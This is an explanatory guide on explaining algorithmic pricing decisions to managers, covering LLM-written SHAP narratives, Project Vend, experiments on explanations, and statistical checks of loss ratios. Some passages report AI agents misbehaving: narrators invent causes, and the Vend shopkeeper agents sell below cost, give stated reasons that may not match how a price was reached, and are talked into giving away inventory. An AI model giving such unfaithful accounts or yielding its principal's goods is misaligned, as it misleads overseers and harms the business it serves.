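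Both ideas are sensible, but they are RoomPriceGenie's claims about its own product. The company reports more than 4,000 customers, though its announcement gives no evidence that hotels price better or earn more with the feature.

The company says the warnings show how a hotel's rules "may be limiting revenue potential". Like the van firm's report on its 10% limit, these warnings should also give the reason for each rule, or every rule will look like a mistake.

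### Language models as narrators

Thousands of explanations a week are too many to write by hand, so a firm may have a language model write them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes the usual process. Software calculates the SHAP values for a case and selects the largest (the top three in that study). It puts them in a prompt with background on the data, an explanation of what SHAP values mean, the case's own figures beside typical ones, and instructions on content and style. The language model then writes a short text from the prompt.

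The researchers had five language models explain 400 unfavorable decisions, such as refused loans, and compared the texts with the SHAP values.

| Language model | Figures correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
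| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The more expensive models did better, and stronger ones are now available. But a firm that needs thousands of texts a week may be tempted to use a small, cheap model.

In most errors of direction, the language model presented something that had counted in a person's favor as a reason for the refusal, because it sounded like one. In the German loan data, for example, having no checking account improved an applicant's chances, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Suppose the van model also counted workshop visits, and frequent visits lowered the forecast because they indicate good maintenance. A language model could easily write that frequent visits had raised the price.

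Some models produced explanations with made-up causes. When all three main inputs pointed toward a student passing, two of the models described strengths as weaknesses, and wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". Other explanations cited a student's poor health, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health. The two small models also left out 3% and 6% of the main inputs.

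A bigger omission occurs if the pricing firm's prompt gives the language model only the SHAP values. The explanation then cannot include the optimizer or the 10% limit, and will present $319 as though the forecast alone had produced it.

*How good is my story?* (2024) presents a basic check in which a second language model reads the finished text and lists the inputs it mentions, with their order and direction. The firm can then compare the list with the SHAP table automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) send any errors back for a rewrite. Of their 100 original texts, 30 had errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 both checking and rewriting, 6 still had errors after one rewrite and 3 after two. When they also had the model improve the flow, the order of the inputs became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

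The checker can also be wrong. He and Martens found that it sometimes reported errors in correct texts. Van den Bulck and colleagues examined 100 of their own checker's lists by hand and found 94 fully correct. He and Martens also had five language models check each text and used the majority result, which improved the results for four of the five models they tested as writers.

These checks do not cover what the language model adds from general knowledge. If it writes that high mileage wears out the gearbox, the firm cannot check that claim against the SHAP table. He and Martens tried an automatic plausibility score, but it was not useful. A firm can forbid such additions or allow only those an engineer has approved.

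For routine prices, the firm may not need a language model. Ordinary software can insert the figures, directions and rules into fixed sentences, like those in the better explanation of $319. A language model can then answer questions that the templates don't cover.

### When a language model sets the price

In all these cases, a separate system produces the price, so the firm has a record to compare with the explanation. If the firm asks a language model to choose the price, it has no such record. The model can always give a reason, but it generates that reason as text too, and nothing guarantees that the reason matches how it reached the price. In the narration studies, language models sometimes gave false reasons even when the correct ones were in the prompt, and here the correct ones are not written down anywhere.

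The best-known commercial trial is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the language model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told Claude to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that Claude still lost money during the first month-long run by selling below cost and giving discounts.

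Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase with newer models. The shopkeeper could always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices rose and became more realistic, and losing weeks became rare.

Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive. This agent announced a minimum margin of 50%, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Someone who read only the announced rules would have had a poor idea of what customers paid.

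A stated reason can also sound better than it is. When an employee proposed buying onions in January at a price fixed in advance, the chief executive agent suggested $0.65 a pound and called it the "middle estimate". That is the midpoint of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80, but the other supplier had listed no price. The match also does not prove that the agent reached the figure by averaging. Another employee had to point out the most important fact, which the agent had missed, that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts for onions.

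Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent that gives a discount to be nice may well say it did so to build customer loyalty.

In another trial, journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager of a San Francisco store forgot a staff policy it had written itself. An agent could forget a pricing policy in the same way, so the firm should keep its own copy of that policy and check prices against it.

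The newest models have also struggled to make money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models started 15 real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and that all 15 lost money over 77 hours. The model with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, sold nothing. The trial was short and produced few sales, so it provides little evidence of how well the models set prices.

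A firm that lets a language model set prices should test the reasons it gives. If the stated reason for a $319 price is mileage, the analyst can repeat the request with average mileage, several times because the answers may vary. If the price doesn't change, mileage alone did not determine it. The analyst should also change details that the explanation left out, such as the customer's name or how friendly the request is. If the price then changes, the explanation was incomplete. It is simpler to let a forecast model and an optimizer set the price and have the language model describe the result.

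### Too many prices and too little time

A manager who spends 30 seconds on each explanation can read 120 an hour. If the firm changes 5,000 prices a week, reading an explanation for each change would take about 42 hours.

Explanations also take time to compute. At BMW, Kernel SHAP needed up to 25 seconds and about 10 gigabytes of memory per explanation. That was acceptable because assessors usually looked at a request some time after it arrived. At 25 seconds each, one machine would need about 35 hours for 5,000 prices and nearly six months for Zalando's 600,000 products. Faster versions of SHAP for tree-based models reduce the computing time, but the manager still has limited time to read the explanations.

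Most prices should get an individual explanation only on request. The firm can automatically explain the prices most likely to need a decision, such as those that a rule changed a lot, those based on forecasts from few past cases, and those for very large contracts. A manager with two hours a week can read about 240 explanations. The firm should therefore set its thresholds to select slightly fewer and fill the remaining places with randomly chosen prices, which may reveal problems that the thresholds miss.

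One explanation can cover the other prices, such as "1,340 prices rose this week because our garages raised their hourly rate." An analyst can check this by recalculating those prices with the old rate.

An outside vendor may refuse to reveal its model or even list the inputs. The firm still knows its own pricing rules and costs, and can explain how they affect the price. When it negotiates the contract, the firm can ask for the forecast, the price before the rules are applied, the number of similar past cases, and permission to submit test quotes. Test quotes let an analyst find out what would change a price without seeing the model.

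If the vendor won't disclose what evidence the forecast is based on, the explanation for the manager should include the sentence "The 12% forecast comes from our vendor, and we have not been able to check it."

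## Testing whether explanations improve managers' decisions

A manager can read a clear and accurate explanation of a price and then make the same decision as before, or a worse one. The BMW researchers asked staff what they thought of the explanations but did not test their decisions. A firm can test whether explanations improve decisions by giving explanations to some managers but not others and comparing the prices the two groups choose.

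### What to measure

| Measure | How to test it | For the van |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Ask what the system would charge if the inputs were different | $310 for a van of average age and mileage |
| Spotting errors | Include some wrong prices and see which ones managers change | $209, because a clerk typed last year's price as $190 instead of $290 |
| Overriding well | Compare the manager's price and the system's price with the best one | Keeping $319 unless the manager knows something the model doesn't |
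| Earning more | Add up the expected profit at the prices managers choose | $17.70 a quote at $319, $15.00 at $310 |

Managers' ability to predict the model is useful only if it helps them set better prices. Profit matters most, but the van firm would have to wait a year to learn its actual profit, and a few extra breakdowns could hide any effect of the explanations. A test should therefore score each price by its expected profit, calculated from correct inputs.

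Adherence is easier to track because pricing software can record it automatically, but it does not measure the quality of decisions. Suppose the software proposes 100 prices and ten are wrong. One manager overrides the ten wrong prices, and another overrides ten of the right ones. Both have an adherence of 90%. A manager who accepts all 100 prices, including the ten wrong ones, has an adherence of 100%.

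High adherence can do harm even when the software works as designed. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* describes laboratory markets in which an algorithm recommended a price of either 4 or 1, and the sellers would have colluded if they had all followed it. Participants followed the advice to charge 4 between 50% and 79% of the time. They ignored the advice to charge 1, which was meant to punish a rival for undercutting, more often. A firm that tracked only adherence would have counted an increase in collusion as an improvement.

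Of the studies on explanations, only those at Zara and in hotels involve people who set prices at work. In another study students set rents, and in another members of the public estimated apartment prices. The rest concern food, medicine, stock, dating and loans. A firm can learn from them what may go wrong, but the size of an effect on medical students is a poor guide to its size on pricing managers.

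### The explanation people like best

Managers may prefer the less useful explanation, so asking which one they prefer is easy but can mislead. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right three times out of four. It explained its answer with either photos of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

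Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists to the photos, and 65% said they trusted the AI that gave the lists more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the photos. A company that chose the more popular explanation would have picked the one that made the AI's errors harder to catch.

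Buçinca and colleagues also had 183 people predict what the AI would decide, which is a common way to test explanations. This time most people preferred the photos, and participants predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either kind of explanation. The test therefore did not reveal which kind was better for catching errors. Predicting the AI forces people to study its explanation, which they can ignore when they are making a decision themselves.

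Explanations helped overall. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation, though the second group had just 19 people.

### Apartment prices and a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the laboratory evidence closest to pricing. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 members of the public used a model to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for.

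In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that made the same prediction for each typical apartment, and only its presentation differed. It used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. These are the average results for ten typical apartments:

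| Model shown | Error in predicting the model | Distance from the model's price | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output much better than the others did, but they followed the model no more closely and estimated prices no more accurately. Having any model made people's estimates much more accurate, but they would have done better still by accepting the model's estimate for every typical apartment.

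The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

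In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made errors harder to catch. The researchers suspected that the formula had caused harm earlier partly because it may have distracted people from the apartment itself. The first two experiments had also asked people to guess the model's price before giving their own, and those who could see the formula guessed a high figure and may have stuck to it.

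The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. Half of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the formula. With the warning, people corrected it more, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who did not.

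This supports putting a flag such as "We have records of only 50 vans like this" before the reasons for a price. However, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, and a pricing system has to find unusual cases itself. They suggest training a second model to find them. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

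The participants were not property experts, and they received a flat fee regardless of accuracy. A manager who prices apartments every day might notice that three bathrooms is unusual without being warned. The researchers themselves used the formula to work out which apartments it would get wrong, and an analyst could do the same with a rate table, so the experiments don't show that readable models are useless.

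### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students each chose drugs for patients in 15 written cases. The language model GPT-4o recommended a drug and was right 73% of the time. Some students also saw its reasons.

The reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The language model wrote equally fluent reasons in both cases, so the students could not use the quality of the writing to tell good advice from bad. The template explanation of the $319 price has the same weakness, because it would read just as well if a clerk had mistyped the van's mileage.

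Overall, the explanations led to more correct decisions, because the AI was usually right. Per 100 decisions, they added about 4.6 correct answers where the AI was right and removed about 1.3 where it was wrong. But if accepting a wrong recommendation cost more than about three and a half times as much as rejecting a right one, the explanations would do more harm than good. The difference can easily be that large in pricing, for example when a manager fails to catch a misplaced decimal point.

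The AI's reasons did more harm when it gave wrong advice as probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". They lowered the students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when the AI named one drug. Khanna and colleagues think the reasons made students too confident in advice that was stated as uncertain. Among the most capable students who were also suitably unsure of themselves, accuracy fell by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong.

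The researchers calculate that giving reasons only when the AI is very confident, or mainly to less capable users, would work better, but they have not tested this with a new group. For a pricing firm, this is a reason to explain uncertain prices differently. Managers still need to know about those prices, but the firm should tell them that the forecast is weak and leave out reasons that make it sound certain.

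### Overruling a model because it looks simple

Explanations can also make people reject good advice. At Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment comparing two models there and interviews with 14 employees.

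In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown describes how staff responded to recommendations from two models. For half the decisions, the recommendations came from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, which anyone could follow. For the other half, they came from an opaque machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Staff accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often. Even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the weighted average led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

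In the interviews, staff described making up stories to explain why the simple model had produced a surprising figure, then correcting the figure based on those stories. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. A pricing manager could do the same with a rate table, reasoning that it is only adding for mileage and that those were easy highway miles. That may be a good reason for an override, or the table may already account for highway miles.

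The models differed in more than readability. Staff knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers believe this also made them more willing to accept its advice. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of readability. A firm could still try involving a few experienced managers when it builds a readable model.

*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an online experiment with 609 people. Participants ran an imaginary bread store, decided how many loaves to order each day without knowing demand, and could earn a bonus that depended on their profit. In 30 of the rounds, participants in most groups could replace their own order with an AI's recommendation.

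| What people learned about the AI | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| Why it recommends what it does | 46.5% |
| How it calculates each order, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both the why and the how | 35.7% |
| Its total profit so far, beside their own | 48.2% |

Adherence dropped most clearly among people who got both explanations. In this experiment, lower adherence meant lower earnings. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI would have, and people could have earned about 10% more on average by always following it. Altintas and colleagues suggest that once people saw how the AI calculated an order, they believed they could calculate a better one themselves.

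When demand varied a lot, people followed the AI more often than when demand was steady (48.3% against 37.5%), but afterward they said they trusted the AI less. A manager who relied on a trust survey would have wrongly concluded that the group with steady demand followed the AI more.

Showing the AI's profit raised trust, but this comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers recruited the group that saw the profit four months after the others.

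### Zara's reference point

The best evidence from real pricing decisions comes from Zara's clearance sales. A pilot of the company's pricing software raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010, country managers often ignored the markdowns it recommended. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven sales campaigns to find out why and what changed the managers' behavior.

The managers' job was to maximize revenue, but they had learned from their old reports to watch stock. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the software for each additional week that a group of products would take to sell out. When they overrode it, they usually cut prices further than it recommended. They seemed to be trying to sell everything, even though a higher price with some stock left over can bring in more money.

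Zara made two changes to the screen. In summer 2011, the screen began to show managers the measure that the software was maximizing, which was revenue from the sale so far divided by the value of the initial stock at full price. This had no significant effect on adherence. Managers had no way to tell whether a score of 43, for example, was good.

In summer 2012, Zara began showing managers their score from the same week of the previous year beside their current one. Adherence in franchise countries, where other companies run the stores, then rose by about 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Neither this change nor the earlier one explained any individual price, but this one gave managers a comparison that helped them understand the goal.

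Zara changed the screen for every country at once, so there was no randomly chosen control group. The researchers instead compared franchises with the countries where Zara owns the stores. Managers in those countries had helped to design the changes and may have responded to them too. The 9.5 points are therefore an estimate, and the true effect could be larger.

The increase also varied with how closely managers had followed the software before. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed it least, and by about 5.5 points among the next-lowest quarter. It did not change among the third quarter, and it fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this could be drift back toward the average, since a manager with an unusually low score in one season will often have a higher one in the next.

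Revenue improved between the 2010 and 2013 winter sales, but this is only a before-and-after comparison, and fashions, weather and the economy also changed. The study shows that an understandable measure probably raised adherence, but it gives much weaker evidence that this made Zara money.

### Explanations or results?

Managers might learn more from seeing how past forecasts turned out than from reading explanations of them. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the chance that couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Some saw a SHAP chart of what influenced the model's predictions in general, some saw a LIME chart of what influenced its prediction for that couple, and some saw neither.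 Half of each group also learned after every case what the couple had decided.

The researchers measured how far people moved toward the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a manager would have charged $290, sees a recommended price of $319 and settles on $310, the weight of advice is 20/29, or about 0.69. A weight of zero means the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the manager adopted it completely.

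Learning the outcomes clearly raised this measure in both experiments. The charts had smaller effects, mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. Neither charts nor outcomes improved accuracy much, even though the AI was better than people on average. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why is it so hard for AI to win user trust* reports that some people in these experiments stopped trusting the AI after one failure. Others went past its advice, for example by raising an estimate from 25% to 75% after seeing the AI's estimate of 50%. That is a weight of advice of two, which a firm that wanted more trust might mistake for a success.

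Feedback on individual cases suits dating better than repair contracts, because the van firm can wait up to a year to learn the outcome, and managers who saw each breakdown as it happened might lose faith in a good model. Results for whole groups, such as "we forecast 120 repairs and had 117", give managers feedback without that risk.

### Managers who never open the explanation

Many people do not look at an explanation unless they have to. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the nightly price of an imaginary rental. They knew similar places had rented for $110 to $170. After they chose a price, a human or AI advisor recommended a higher or lower one, and they could ask for the reasons before deciding. Every recommendation would have raised their expected revenue.

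Only half of the students asked for an explanation, and they were less likely to ask an AI than a human. Many who asked still kept their own price. Students were also less willing to lower their price than to raise it. Cutting a price feels like a loss, even when the higher chance of a booking brings in more money on average.

*Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation*, the journal article on the experiment, concludes that asking for an explanation had little effect on whether students followed the advice. Because the students chose whether to see an explanation, this result does not show how explanations would affect everyone. Those who asked may already have doubted the advice.

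People may also deliberately avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans using an AI's default predictions. When an explanation revealed that the AI had marked down women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment wanted the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics.

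In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations would have added to their private information and improved their decisions. A firm that puts explanations behind a click should therefore expect many managers to miss them, including some who need them. Anything a manager must know, such as a warning about a weak forecast, should appear beside the price.

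### Hotel managers and the cost of an override

Hendriks, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking About The Consequences*, worked with a provider of hotel pricing software to find out why managers overrode prices even when they had explanations. They identified two reasons. Managers judged some prices unfair without comparing them with the market, and they did not realize how much revenue an override could cost.

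The researchers built a prototype that showed reference points, such as competitors' prices, and estimated the revenue a manager would lose by overriding its prices. Hotel managers used it while saying their thoughts aloud. They accepted the design and said they intended to follow its prices more.

Intentions are weak evidence of what people will do when they are busy, and the study did not measure revenue. Thinking aloud may also have affected the managers' reactions. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, eight of the 11 people who thought aloud while doing the food task preferred the photos, although most people who had done the same task silently preferred the ingredient lists. The researchers suspect that talking made people study the explanations more carefully.

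A warning about lost profit can also discourage a good override as strongly as a bad one. If the manager knows that the van will do much lighter work and the true chance of a repair is 6%, charging $310 instead of $319 would earn about $2.70 more per quote, rather than $2.70 less.

### A test a firm could run

None of these studies randomly gave explanations to some working pricing managers and compared their profits with those of managers who got none. A firm can run a small version of this experiment itself, using past quotes so that no customer is affected.

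The analyst could start with 60 quotes, of which 40 have sound prices, ten contain planted errors, and ten come with a fact that the model lacks, such as a note that the van will soon move to city deliveries. The errors should come from different stages, such as a missing digit in the mileage, expenses counted twice, or a typing error in last year's price. If last year's price is mistakenly entered as $190, the 10% rule limits the new price to $209, and the firm loses an average of $71 per sale. The analyst should run each faulty input through the real system so that managers see the explanation it would produce.

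One randomly chosen group of managers sees the details of each van and the proposed price. Another sees the same details and price with the explanation. If there are enough managers, a third group can see a warning on unusual quotes instead of the explanation, since a warning may provide most of the explanation's benefit with much less reading.

All groups need enough information to make a good decision. *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that researchers often define the task too loosely to be able to attribute poor results to human bias. In this test, managers should know that the goal is expected profit, what the pricing rules are, and how the firm will score their decisions. A manager is not at fault for missing an error that nothing on the screen reveals.

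Some details of the setup can spoil the results:

- Managers may trust the system less after they notice an error. The errors should therefore come at the same points in the sequence for everyone, while the quotes that contain them vary, as Buçinca and colleagues arranged in their experiments.
- The firm should not claim an accuracy that the planted errors make false. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, criticizes an experiment that led people to expect an AI to be 85% accurate and then altered its answers until it was right only 58% of the time. Following such advice is hardly a bias. The firm can simply say that some prices contain deliberate mistakes.
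- If managers give their own price first, they should do so for all 60 quotes before seeing any explanations. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen the two-input formula began to use it in their supposedly independent first estimates.
- Questions about predicting the model, trust and satisfaction should come at the end, because they draw attention to the explanation.

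The test also needs enough managers. Suppose managers catch half of the planted errors without explanations, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 65%. It needs about 170 attempts in each group, or 17 managers with ten errors each. It will need more managers, perhaps twice as many, if some are much better than others at catching errors. A firm with only a dozen managers can have each one price half the quotes with explanations and half without, in random order, and compare each manager's two halves. This design needs fewer managers, although what they learn from the explanations may affect how they price the other quotes.

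Before the test starts, the firm should write down its main measure, what counts as catching an error, and what result would justify using the explanations. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever measure improved. Expected profit is the best main measure, but the analyst has to adjust it because the test contains far more errors than normal work.

Suppose the test, leaving aside the quotes with extra facts, has these results:

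| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound prices that managers made worse | 20% | 10% |
| Planted errors that managers missed | 50% | 60% |

With explanations, managers accept more of both the sound prices and the wrong ones, so adherence goes up. Whether the test results favor explanations depends on how often prices are wrong in actual use. Suppose that making a sound price worse costs $2.70 and missing an error costs $80. If one price in 100 is wrong, explanations reduce the average cost of bad decisions from 93 to 75 cents a quote. If one in 20 is wrong, they raise it from $2.51 to $2.66.

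Reading explanations also costs money. A manager who earns $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds on an explanation uses 50 cents' worth of time. When errors are rare, that is more than the explanation saves, so the firm should test explaining only selected quotes.

If the explanations pass, the next step is a trial on live quotes. Huelden and colleagues ran field experiments on overrides at Zalando, so a large company can do this during normal business. The firm can give explanations to a random half of its managers for several months, long enough for the novelty to wear off, and compare the two groups' expected profit first and actual profit later. The live trial must not include planted errors, because real customers would pay the wrong prices.

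## Telling bad luck from a faulty model after losses

Suppose the van firm sells 1,000 contracts at $319 and 150 of the vans need the repair, instead of the 120 the model forecast. The contracts bring in $279,000 after expenses, but the repairs cost $300,000, so the firm loses $21,000. The manager has to decide whether the model was wrong or the firm had bad luck.

### Two errors of judgment

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate decisions such as a physician's choice to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave higher ratings when the patient survived. Those who were asked said they should ignore the outcome, but it affected their ratings anyway. In *Outcomes Affect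 Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 people and found a stronger effect.

A manager who blames the model for 150 repairs would probably have praised it for 100, although the forecast was 12% either way.

The second error is to give up on a model after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts and errors chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

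Later findings limit this result. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people often give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm, so the distrust seems to come from seeing errors rather than from a general dislike of algorithms. In the dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, people who learned the outcomes relied on the AI more on average.

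A manager can guard against both errors by writing down, before the contracts start, which results would count as evidence against the model.

### How much luck can explain

If the vans break down independently, the number of repairs has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 10, so in roughly two years out of three the number will be within 10 of the expected 120. The firm loses money if it makes 140 or more repairs, which would happen in about 3% of years even if the contracts were priced correctly.

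But vans don't break down independently, because a hard winter strains all of them at once. Suppose the average rate really is 12%, but the rate in a single year varies around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The standard deviation of the number of repairs then rises from 10 to about 18.

| Repairs in the year | Chance if vans break down independently | Chance if the yearly rate also varies |
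|---|---|---|
| 140 or more (any loss) | 3% | 14% |
| 150 or more (a loss of at least $21,000) | 0.3% | 5% |

Whether the firm should judge the model faulty therefore depends heavily on the 1.5 points. The firm can estimate that figure from past years by measuring how much the yearly rate moved and subtracting the movement that chance alone would cause. With only five or six years of records, the estimate will be rough. The firm should settle on the figure before the results come in, because any loss can be blamed on bad luck if the figure is set high enough.

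The 5% in the last row is the chance of a year this bad if the model is right, not the chance that the model is right. To judge the model, the manager also needs to know how likely such a year would be if the model were wrong. If the true average were 15%, exactly 150 repairs would be about four times as likely as at 12%. If one in ten of the firm's models is wrong by this much, the 150 repairs raise the chance that this one is wrong from 10% to about 30%. That is enough to justify investigating the model but not to conclude that it is wrong. If the vans had broken down independently, the same 150 repairs would have raised the chance to about 86%.

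A profit is weak evidence too. If the true average is 15%, the firm will still make money in more than one year out of four, and nobody is likely to investigate in those years.

### Twenty books and twelve months

Suppose the firm has 20 separate books of contracts (vans, trucks, forklifts and so on) and investigates any book whose result would occur at most 5% of the time under a correct model. Even if all 20 models are correct, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A manager who hears only about the worst book will therefore hear an alarming result in most years.

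Testing each book at a stricter level of 0.25% brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But the van book would then need about 172 repairs to trigger an alarm. If the true average were 15%, the stricter test would trigger an alarm only about one year in eight, while the original test, which needs about 150 repairs, would do so about half the time. A firm that can investigate cheaply should keep the original test and treat an alarm as a reason to look at new data.

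The 64% figure also assumes that the books are independent. If six of them trigger alarms in the same winter, the winter is a more likely cause than six faulty models.

Checking one book repeatedly causes a similar problem. An analyst who tests the running total every month at the 5% level has roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm during the year, because the total has 12 chances to cross the threshold. With four planned checks a year, testing each at just under 2% keeps the overall chance at about 5%.

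A sequential test lets the analyst check the results as often as she likes. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible rates, such as 12% and 15%. The score starts at 1. Each van that needs the repair multiplies the score by 0.15/0.12, or 1.25. Each van that finishes its year without the repair multiplies it by 0.85/0.88, or about 0.97. If the score reaches 19, the analyst concludes that the rate is 15%, and if it falls to 1/19, she concludes that it is 12%. If the true rate is one of these two, she has about a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is the other.

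This test needs about 700 completed contracts on average, while a single test with the same error rates needs about 1,400. But this simple version treats the vans as independent, so a hard winter could push the score to 19 even if the model is sound. To prevent this, the analyst would have to include yearly variation in both sides of the comparison.

### The actual-to-expected ratio

Insurers commonly summarize results with the actual-to-expected ratio:

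actual-to-expected ratio = observed losses / losses the model forecast

The van book's ratio of actual to forecast losses is 150/120, or 1.25. A ratio above 1 means losses were higher than forecast, but how worrying the excess is depends on the size of the book. With 1,000 contracts and the yearly variation above, a correct model will usually give a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. With 100 contracts, the range is about 0.4 to 1.6, so a report should show the number of claims beside the ratio.

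The firm should also calculate separate ratios for the number of repairs and their cost. If the model correctly forecasts that 120 vans will need the repair, but garages raise its price from $2,000 to $2,200, the ratio for cost is 1.10 even though the ratio for the number of repairs is 1.00.

Like a row in a calibration table, a ratio of 1.00 can hide large errors that cancel out:

| | Contracts | Repairs forecast | Actual repairs | Ratio | Profit |
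|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway vans | 600 | 72 | 48 | 0.67 | $71,400 |
| City vans | 400 | 48 | 72 | 1.50 | −$32,400 |
| All vans | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | $39,000 |

The firm makes exactly the profit it planned, but its profit on highway vans is covering its losses on city vans. If a rival offers a lower price for highway vans and those customers leave, the firm keeps the city contracts, on which it loses an average of $81 each. A hard winter can't explain this pattern, because it would push both ratios up.

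Dividing the book into groups brings back false alarms, because one of 20 groups will usually look bad by chance. An analyst should choose the groups in advance, starting with those that a competitor could win separately.

Ratios can also mislead when some claims have yet to arrive. In *Report of the Model Validation and Monitoring in Personal Lines Pricing*, British actuaries Berry, Hemming and colleagues (2009) used only data that were "run off", meaning complete. They point out that sales data may take up to a few weeks to settle and that incomplete data are a bigger problem for claims.

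Suppose the van firm sells its 1,000 contracts evenly over a calendar year and counts 57 repairs on December 31. The average contract has run for only six months, so the firm should expect 60 repairs so far, half the full forecast of 120. If garages also take six weeks to send their invoices, only about 46 of those 60 should be on the books yet. The ratio of actual to expected repairs is then 1.24, which points to a likely loss. Ignoring the invoice delay would give a ratio of 0.95, and comparing the 57 repairs with the full forecast would give 0.48, which would make the result look very good.

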